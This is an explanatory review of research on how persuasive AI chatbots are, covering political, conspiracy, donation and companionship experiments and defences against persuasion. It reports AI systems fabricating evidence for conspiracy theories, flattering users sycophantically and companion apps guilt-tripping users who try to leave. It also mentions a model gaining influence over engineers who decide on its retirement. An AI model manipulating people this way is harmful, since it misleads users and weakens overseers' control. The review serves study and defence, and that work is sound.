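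The researchers also did their own post-training, using a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to score replies by how much each would change someone's opinion, instead of by how much people would like it. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so a group that wants a persuasive AI doesn't need a large company's resources or permission. The gain for commercial models was much smaller, about 0.6 points, perhaps because their draft replies resembled one another.

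Personal information had surprisingly little effect. Some versions of the AI were given the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and others were also given details such as age, gender and political party. This information never added more than a point to the AI's persuasive effect. The result counts against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by tailoring arguments to them, at least when it has only a short questionnaire to work from.

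Techniques from psychology didn't help much either. Models were less persuasive when asked to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to use deep canvassing, which draws people into talking about their own experiences, than when told to be as persuasive as they could. Asking for facts and evidence worked best. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, the slowed AI in the later experiments, which made 25 fewer claims, should have lost 7.5 points. It lost 4.2, so additional claims probably matter less when there are already many.

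An instruction to use facts doesn't make every model more persuasive, however. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to newer models in experiments with 19,145 people. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models less persuasive. For GPT-4.1, it cut the effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. These points measure the increase in the percentage of people who support a policy, so they aren't comparable with changes in average attitude. The instruction may affect each model's arguments differently, and the experiments don't directly test how the number of claims affects persuasion.

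Chen and colleagues also compared the chatbots with a campaign video. On university fees for illegal immigrants, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points and the video by 13.5. But the video lasted no more than a minute, while the typical chatbot wrote over 600 words. The comparison is realistic for a campaign deciding how to spend its money, but it doesn't show that the chatbots' arguments were better.

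More persuasive versions of the AI also tended to be less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of all claims accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

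The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't persuade people any better. The most likely explanation for the errors is that a model pushed to produce many claims runs out of good ones. Most political issues have plenty of true arguments on either side, so made-up claims add little persuasive power.

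### Whether the truth has an advantage

A question with a right answer gives a clearer measure of harm than a political opinion does. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore used a quiz with two possible answers per question. They paid quiz takers for correct answers, and paid human persuaders for steering them towards a particular answer, which was right about half the time. Quiz takers knew their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful. The AI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

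| Partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right one | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude affected people's accuracy more than the human persuaders did, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. People misled by Claude did only slightly better than the 50% they would have scored by guessing. The losses were larger than the gains partly because people who start at 70% have more room to fall than to rise. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 also beat human persuaders at promoting wrong answers, but not clearly at promoting right ones.

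Quiz takers became more wary of Claude as the quiz went on. Claude's lead over humans in getting people to follow its advice started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point per question, which leaves roughly 4 points by the tenth. The decline came mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers. People who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments became less likely to follow its advice afterwards, because they already knew the answer and could tell that Claude was wrong.

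People are much worse at spotting errors on subjects they know less about. In the policy experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate with participants' impression that the persuader had "lied or made things up". The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

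Liu and colleagues suggest that confident language helped Claude persuade people. Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often than human persuaders did, and this partly accounted for its lead over them. But the AI models in the policy experiments used fewer such words than the humans and still outperformed them. Confidence may matter more in a quick exchange about trivia, where there are fewer facts to offer.

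Arguing for a conspiracy theory is a harder test of an AI's persuasiveness, because most of the good evidence is against the theory. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. There was no comparison group, but earlier experiments with this method had found almost no change in belief after an unrelated chat.

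OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. The standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for a conspiracy theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against one. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the chatbot fabricated evidence, then fell to 10% after the researchers had the model correct its false claims. Corrections worked for most others too, and on average left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. However, the corrections came immediately afterwards and from the same kind of system that had misled people, and someone who picks up a false belief outside an experiment may never receive one.

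Average shifts were similar in both directions, but large shifts toward the truth were more common. About 16% of people who heard arguments against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for one.

Costello and colleagues then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It remained about as good at reducing belief, but when it argued for a theory it raised belief by only 4.6 points. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect while making far fewer false claims, apparently by using true statements to mislead. False claims made the model more persuasive here, but not in the political experiments, perhaps because a false theory has fewer true facts in its favour.

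The final experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and lowered belief by 14.0 points. Claude had a larger effect than Gemini even though 41% of its claims in favour of the theories were false, compared with about 89% of Gemini's.

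People were more careful about what they would share than about what they believed. After arguments against a theory, the proportion of participants willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. Arguments for the theory changed what people believed but hardly increased that proportion. The posts were mock-ups that nobody published, but the result suggests that some people privately accept a claim without trusting it enough to share it publicly.

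### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports a gap between belief and behaviour. In two experiments with 14,779 people, AI raised the signing of real petitions by up to 19.7 percentage points, but its effects on people's attitudes didn't predict its effects on their actions. Information drove the changes in attitude, but there was no evidence that it drove the changes in behaviour.

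In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested AI's ability to raise money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus they had just received. Claude was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve in practice, a method that had worked in the earlier research on behaviour.

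People who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6p more on average than people who had an unrelated chat, and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3p more. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to donate than the canvassers did, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts. Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. These ratings don't show that warmth caused the donations, since people may think well of someone who has convinced them.

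The result is impressive, but the sum was small and the money was a gift from the researchers. The canvassers also had to work by text instead of on doorsteps, which probably took away much of what makes them good at their job.

### How long the effects last

The effects of a single chat fade. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations in their first three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked participants for their opinions again, and 2,782 replied. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero, which left AI 1.5 points ahead. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on their giving.

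Experiments with shorter follow-ups have found that more of the effect remains. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements lasted at least two weeks. These experiments used different models and subjects, so their results can't be combined into a single curve showing how the effect fades, but most of the loss probably happens within the first few months.

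Even a small lasting change is evidence of real persuasion, because someone who changed their answer only to please the researchers would have little reason to give the same answer ten months later. But an average change of 1.9 points is modest, and a campaign trying to influence an election would need to talk to people shortly before the vote or keep talking to them.

### From paid strangers to daily users

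The main obstacle to mass persuasion may be getting people to have the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that many people would choose to have a long, fact-filled political discussion with a chatbot without being paid. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects persuasive ability to be hard to turn into influence outside the laboratory.

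This objection is much weaker for people who work with a model. An engineer at an AI company may read thousands of words from it every day because the job requires it. If people are persuaded by the amount of information, the engineer gets far more of it than any participant did, and the effects have less time to fade between conversations. Suppose each week's conversations moved someone's view by 5 points and a fifth of the total shift faded before the next week. The shift would grow toward 25 points, where the weekly loss would equal the weekly gain. Nobody knows whether influence accumulates like this. The engineer might equally have heard every good argument by the second week and stopped paying attention.

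Claude's lead in the quiz shrank within ten questions, which seems to support the more reassuring possibility. But about half of its advice was deliberately wrong, so people soon had reason to distrust it. Users of a coding assistant that is right nearly every time would learn to trust it. Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users were harder to persuade, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. Many developers probably use AI often and also trust it, and frequent users may have been more sceptical before they ever used a chatbot.

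An engineer deciding whether to give a model access to email also differs from someone asked about an unfamiliar government policy. She knows the subject, can run tests and can ask colleagues she has known for years. AI's lead over human strangers doesn't show that it would be more persuasive than those colleagues. On the other hand, she may want to give the model access, whereas few participants had anything to gain from the policies they discussed.

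Almost all the models in these experiments also had instructions to persuade. A model helping someone fix a program usually has no such instructions, and the person isn't expecting an argument. If the model influenced that person's opinion of it, it would do so through months of useful work and passing remarks, which ratings taken before and after one chat can't capture.

Researchers have begun to study repeated contact. *Talk2AI* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of four models, had them discuss the same subject, such as climate change, over four weeks, and tracked changes in their opinions and trust. This is closer to daily use, but the researchers still chose the subject. A study of people who work with a model would need to follow them for months in their ordinary work and record their decisions about the model. Ideally, it would also randomly assign some teams to a different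 model.

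## Experiments on whether a human-like manner adds influence

A human-like manner could add influence in two ways. It could make an AI more convincing within one conversation, because people may take advice more readily from someone friendly. Or it could build a relationship that changes what people do later, such as how often they return, how much they confide and what they would give up to keep the AI. Experiments need to measure the two separately, because people can grow fond of a chatbot without changing their minds about anything else. A single conversation with an unfamiliar AI can't test for the second effect, which might arise when a programmer works with the same model every day and comes to like it.

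*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) tested eight versions of an advice-giving assistant, with different combinations of name, picture and writing style. Writing style had the largest effect on how human the assistant seemed. A human photo added a little, while calling it David instead of bot#15789 added nothing on its own. A friendly chatbot would therefore probably keep most of its human-likeness if a company removed its name and face.

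### Friendliness in a single conversation

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested the effect of an assistant's friendliness separately from that of its arguments. The 407 participants considered an invented city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other services. Participants decided whether to approve the money and rated their confidence in the experts, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone, but its warm version added greetings, praise such as "Great question" and emojis. Some participants also received explanations tailored to their job, studies or hobbies.

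The neutral, untailored assistant was the most persuasive. Warmth and tailoring each reduced its effect on people's confidence in the experts, and using both together had about the same effect as using neither. The disadvantage was no longer clear once the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the replies, so warmth may not have done any harm, but it didn't help. Most people who had approved the money changed their decision after the chat, whichever version they talked to. However, emojis and stock praise are a crude imitation of charm and may have seemed out of place in a discussion of flooding.

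In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 804 people to imagine themselves in a dispute, such as a quarrel with relatives, and to read an AI's verdict on whether they were in the wrong. Some read the verdict in an impersonal style, and others read the same content in the style of a close friend. Which style they read made no difference to their views of who was right.

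A friendly tone did affect how much people trusted the AI's character. The researchers' estimates imply that either a friendly tone or a favourable verdict alone raised this trust by roughly half a point on a scale from 0 to 7, and that having both raised it no further. A friendly tone may therefore help an AI deliver bad news without losing someone's trust, even if the person is no more likely to accept the news.

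Other results also suggest that seeming human doesn't necessarily make an AI more convincing. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI to human speed, people found it more human but less persuasive, although it also gave them fewer facts. *CompanionSim* (2026) found that Americans rated chatbots slightly lower for likability and competence when the chatbots behaved like companions. Claims about having a relationship with the user lowered the ratings most consistently. Women reacted against this behaviour, while men and younger participants showed no clear reaction.

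Rapport can increase influence in some settings. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people watched one AI try to persuade another before deciding their own views. Their attitudes changed more when the second AI was persuaded, and an icebreaker chat beforehand strengthened the effect. People may have followed the second AI because it seemed to be on their side, rather than because the persuader charmed them.

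The effect of human-likeness also depends on where people live. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) found that a more human-like chatbot seemed more human to people in every country sampled. But this didn't always make people trust it or talk to it more, and a design choice that helped in one country could backfire in another. Most of the other experiments discussed here used British or American participants, so their results may not hold elsewhere.

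### How warmth changes the answers

The flood-barrier experiment kept the assistant's arguments fixed, but in a real product a change of manner can also change the advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) showed this with five models in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote the AI's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. They then asked the original and warm models questions with known answers.

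The warm models made more mistakes on every type of question. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, from starting rates between 4% and 35%, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Warmth also raised error rates more when the user sounded sad.

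Retraining can damage a model in other ways, so the researchers also used the same conversations to train two of the models to be cold. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than before to 13 lower, which suggests that warmth, not retraining itself, was the problem. The warm models still did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the change. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

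Ibrahim and colleagues tested models, not people, so their results don't show whether anyone would believe the wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues measured how agreement affects people, but they produced that agreement through their choice of replies and instructions rather than by training models for warmth. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

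In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's behaviour as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the approving AI than with the disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| What people rated | Imagined dispute | Their own conflict |
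|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People also trusted the approving AI more, rated its answers about 9% higher, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. People described the approving and disapproving AIs as objective or fair equally often.

These figures measure the difference between the effects of an approving AI and a disapproving one. There was no neutral adviser, so some of the difference could come from the disapproving AI making people doubt themselves. The researchers also asked what people intended to do, but didn't check whether anyone apologised. Still, the two studies suggest how warmth could influence beliefs indirectly. Training a model to be warm can make it agree more, and agreement can make people surer of themselves. An experiment in which people talked to Ibrahim's warm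 and original models could test both steps together.

### Four weeks with a friendlier model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on relationships. The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations as it processes text, to change how strongly the model's replies encouraged a relationship with the user. Adding the vector made the replies more likely to include jokes, talk of feelings and past experiences, and personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made them cold and formal. The researchers also added or subtracted half the usual amount, which gave them five versions, including the unchanged model.

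They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of these versions. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or British policy. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was | +7.4 |
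| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it, including acting on its advice | +2.7 |
| Seeing it as a friend instead of a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI is conscious or has feelings | +4.9 |

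People became more attached to the friendlier versions without finding them more useful. Their mood was slightly better straight after a conversation, but four weeks of contact had no detectable effect on their emotional health, loneliness or social connections.

The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions also faded. People found them 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, as they tired of the friendly versions and came to like the cold ones more. Even so, participants felt increasingly sad when the week's conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster among people with the friendly versions. Most of that rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model.

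Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as wanting something more while liking it less, and they found it in 23% of participants. They estimate that one additional person would develop it for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version of the AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The estimate rose to one for every 11 when they compared friendly conversations about personal matters with cold ones about policy.

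People may say they are sad without feeling much, so the researchers also let them stay, unpaid, to say goodbye to the model before its servers shut down. In all, 44% did. But the friendlier versions didn't receive clearly more goodbyes overall, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. The goodbyes are therefore weaker evidence than the ratings that manner has an effect.

Attachment and appeal peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, when the researchers added half the usual amount of the vector. The full amount put some people off. Companion-like chatbots and emoji-filled replies may have done badly in the shorter experiments because they were also too friendly. Kirk and colleagues compared their versions with 100 commercial and open models, and estimated that the typical model released in 2025 fell a little over halfway between the unchanged model and the version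 with the strongest effects.

The vector made the model far more sycophantic as well as more human-like, so some of the attachment may have come from the model agreeing with users. Talking about personal matters instead of policy raised people's reliance on the AI by 8.6 points, about three times as much as a friendlier manner did. Letting the model remember earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes.

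### Voice, faces and loneliness

A voice probably makes an AI seem more human than text does. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI compared the two. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive.

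People in the text group spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 5.56 minutes in the neutral voice group and 6.16 in the engaging voice group. Some of the difference between voice and text may reflect the time it takes to speak. The gap between the two voices, only 0.6 minutes a day, is a better measure of the effect of manner.

The March 2025 version of the paper reports that voice users were less lonely than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. They were also less emotionally dependent on it, especially if they had the engaging voice. These differences were tiny, at about 0.04 for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4. But *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) says that what appears to be the same trial found no significant effect of voice on loneliness or on socialising with other people.

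Comparing people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot can also hide part of the harm from an engaging voice, because the voice may make people talk more, and talking more may make them dependent. People who used the chatbot most did end up lonelier and more dependent, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and dependent they were at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so something else, such as a bad month, might have caused both the heavy use and the loneliness. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

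In Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The researchers found no overall difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that the trial had 183 participants and that, four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. A trial of this size could miss a small effect, but its results are a reason not to assume that every pleasant daily habit of using an AI reflects a bond with it.

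*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with an AI shifted people's views even when the AI had no instructions to persuade. The experiment had no text version for comparison, so it can't show whether the voice contributed to the shift.

Newer experiments try to isolate the effect of a voice or face. *What's the Difference?* (2026) has each participant make a medical diagnosis and then hear an AI confirm or contradict it in a human-like or machine-like voice. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) compares four animated characters with a text chatbot and with no conversation, and measures environmental attitudes immediately and at a follow-up. The follow-up is especially useful because people might find a character engaging at first but lose interest after a few meetings.

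### Chatbots that won't say goodbye

Some companion apps use a human-like manner to keep people from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) tested six of them in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They had a GPT model play a human user, chat briefly with each app's characters and then say something like "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each app and identified six manipulative tactics. Some replies suggested that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and others pressed the user with questions or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that five of the six apps used such tactics, including guilt, hints that the user would miss something, and descriptions of physically holding the user back.

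The tactics also increased engagement when researchers tested them on the general public. Many of those people probably had no long relationship with the chatbot, so this kind of pressure may work in a first conversation. But people who keep replying don't necessarily like the chatbot or believe it. They may reply out of guilt, curiosity or a wish to complain, and may still avoid the app the next day.

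### Why charm may matter more over months

In a single argument, the content can sway people as well as the friendly tone. If two assistants give a woman the same reasons for rejecting a flood budget, she has little reason to prefer the friendlier one. She also loses nothing by disagreeing with a chatbot she will never use again.

A user who has formed a relationship with an AI has something to lose, so after several months she might avoid a subject that spoils the mood. A pleasant manner can also keep her talking longer, which gives the AI more chances to influence her by argument. If she confides in it, the AI learns which arguments matter to her, although the experiments with short questionnaires suggest that this kind of knowledge may add little to its influence.

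Some evidence supports this difference between one conversation and many. Kirk and colleagues gave another 1,506 people a single session and questioned them again about a month later. One session with a friendlier model had no clear effect on whether they believed that AI is conscious or their plans to seek AI companionship, while four weeks of sessions affected both. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) recounts a much older experiment that also supports the difference. Bickmore and Picard had people use a computer character for a month and found that deliberate relationship-building could affect liking, trust and willingness to continue.

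However, the appeal of a friendly manner also fades. The gap in how engaging people found Kirk's friendly and cold versions narrowed during the trial. At the same rate, it would have disappeared about two weeks after the trial ended, though it might equally have levelled out. A plain assistant that is reliably useful could eventually earn as much loyalty, with users deferring to it instead of becoming attached to it.

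It is also uncertain whether attachment makes people easier to persuade. It might affect their actions even if it doesn't change their opinions. In Tappin's petition experiments, information didn't seem to be what got people to sign, and manner is one possible reason they did.

Kirk and colleagues collected data that could help settle this. Each week, their participants also discussed moral dilemmas with the AI and talked about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers have reserved those results for a separate paper. If the friendly versions raise no more money than the cold ones by the fourth week, attachment probably adds little to persuasion on subjects unrelated to the AI. It could still matter when the subject is the AI itself, because an engineer who would miss a model already has a reason to argue against retiring it, even without a request from the model.

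## Experiments on whether people can resist

When researchers ask people how much advertising or propaganda influences them, people usually say it influences others more than themselves, a pattern psychologists call the third-person effect. An engineer who knows that people grow attached to chatbots might similarly expect this knowledge to protect her.

This confidence can stop people from learning to defend themselves, because they think persuasion tricks work only on others. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues taught students to tell real authorities in advertisements from fake ones, such as a model dressed as a stockbroker. The training worked best when students first judged an advertisement and the researchers then pointed out that they had found a fake expert convincing. Telling students that such tricks work on everyone helped much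 less.

The result with advertisements may not carry over to chatbots. A fake stockbroker is easy to recognise once people know to look for one, but a chatbot's arguments have no such giveaway, and some of them may be good.

### Staying unmoved, noticing and recovering

Resisting persuasion can mean staying unmoved, noticing the attempt, or recovering afterwards. Suppose a man asks a car dealership's chatbot about a used car. He might notice that it mentions only the car's good points but buy the car anyway. He might notice nothing but not buy it because he is short of money. Or he might notice nothing, buy the car, and lose his enthusiasm for it a month later.

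Experiments often measure only one of these. In some research, for example, AI's effect faded over several months. That is a kind of recovery, but it doesn't mean that people saw through the arguments. Participants were very poor at telling which persuaders had made inaccurate claims.

### Knowing that the speaker is an AI

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested the simplest protection, a label. Each of 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in support of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and gave the rest no label.

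The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but their support rose almost exactly as much as that of people who saw no label. Support rose about a point more with the human label than with the AI label, a difference that could be due to chance. Older people reacted somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one. Political party, education, experience with AI and prior knowledge of the policy did not clearly affect how people responded to the labels.

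The result on prior knowledge concerns only how people responded to the label, not to the message. Knowing the right answer probably does help people resist, as it did for the confident quiz takers who began to ignore Claude's advice. The experiment could also have missed a small benefit from labelling, since its margin of error allows for the AI label reducing the message's effect by up to 1.7 points, a little under a fifth. The label called the AI an expert, which may have made it sound like a recommendation.

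Other research on labels seems to conflict with this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a study in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI. In another, people thought an AI adviser less competent but were no less willing to use or share its advice. People can be moved by an argument they judge unpersuasive, which may explain much of the conflict. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that in earlier work, too, labels often changed people's ratings of AI content more readily than what they chose or shared.

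Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues weren't told what they were talking to. Labeling it as an AI might not have reduced its effect by much, although a chat gives people more time to think about the label than a single message does.

### Warnings about the AI's motives

A label identifies the speaker but not its aims. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) instead tested a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

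In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's starting view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle. Overall, people who had read the warning changed their attitudes 48% less than people who hadn't, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%.

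In absolute terms, the reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Without a warning, attitudes moved by about 8.4 points, though this estimate is very uncertain. (Dividing these figures doesn't give 48% because the researchers calculated a percentage for each topic and type of argument before averaging.) Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this gave them no detectable extra protection. They could probably tell from its first message anyway.

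*Sensed but Not Told* describes a theory, the Persuasion Knowledge Model, that would explain why the warning worked better than the label. Under this theory, people reinterpret a message once they recognise the tactic behind it. Unlike the label "An AI wrote this", the warning "it may show you only one side" reveals a tactic. But the two studies used different models, topics and formats, so nobody has yet compared a label with a warning fairly.

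The warning is the most promising easy-to-add protection so far, but the evidence is limited. The paper has not been peer reviewed, the researchers measured attitudes right after the chat, and each participant saw the warning before only one conversation. People might soon mostly ignore a warning that appears above every conversation. About half the persuasive effect also remained despite the warning, so a warning like the one in Barnes's definition of highly competent persuasion would be only a partial obstacle.

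A smaller change of mind also isn't always better. These political questions have reasonable arguments on both sides, and warned participants may have discounted good arguments along with bad ones. If people saw the same warning before an honest AI tried to correct their belief in a conspiracy theory, they might be more likely to keep believing it. Orchinik and Rand found no clear fall in people's general trust in AI, which is somewhat reassuring, but they didn't test whether the warning helped people tell good arguments from bad.

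### Practice with weakened examples

Psychologists use a method called inoculation, in which people practise on weakened examples of manipulation before they encounter it for real. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces the method to William McGuire, who compared it to vaccination in 1961. In a field experiment, researchers showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos about tactics such as scapegoating and false dichotomies. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* argues that people need the same kind of direct experience with AI's failures, because information about them is not enough.

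Inoculation has a fairly good record against misinformation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation made people more discerning without making them distrust everything. But in five other studies with 7,286 people, inoculation against emotional manipulation made people better at spotting manipulation but no better at judging what was true, unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. This makes sense, because a frightening headline about a flood can be both manipulative and true.

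Most of this research used posts, videos and other fixed material. Manipulation is harder to resist in a conversation, because a chatbot can mix one manipulative answer with five helpful ones, and the person has to respond in real time.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, a 2026 trial, participants played the part of a language model going through its training, then met chatbots that tried to persuade them in scenarios such as a charity appeal and a hotel booking. The exercise cut the odds of persuasion by 42%, so a chatbot that would persuade half of untrained people would persuade about 37% of trained ones. The result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a larger trial might find a smaller effect.

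The exercise doesn't seem to have made people refuse everything. Among participants the chatbot persuaded to give to charity, those who had been trained gave more. Although trained participants gave in less often, they tended to rate the chatbots as more persuasive than untrained participants did. The exercise may have made them better at noticing persuasion, or just taught them to expect it.

### Correction afterwards

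Immediate corrections worked well in Costello's experiments on conspiracy theories. But older research on misinformation found that people often keep relying on a claim after accepting that it was false, especially if they have nothing to put in its place.

People who recover from persuasion can correct their beliefs more easily than they can undo what they did while persuaded. A voter who changes her mind a week after the election can't take back her vote. A company that regrets giving an agent access to its email can remove the access, but it can't unsend the agent's messages or make the agent's operators forget what they read.

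### Whether expertise protects

Most of the relevant experiments on experts have studied doctors, and they usually test whether experts defer to AI rather than whether its arguments persuade them. Excessive deference is called automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

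*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
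|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. They saw only a suggested category, with no argument or charm, after a short run of correct suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar pattern in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, whose accuracy fell below its starting level when the AI's advice was wrong.

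Training in AI doesn't make doctors immune either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

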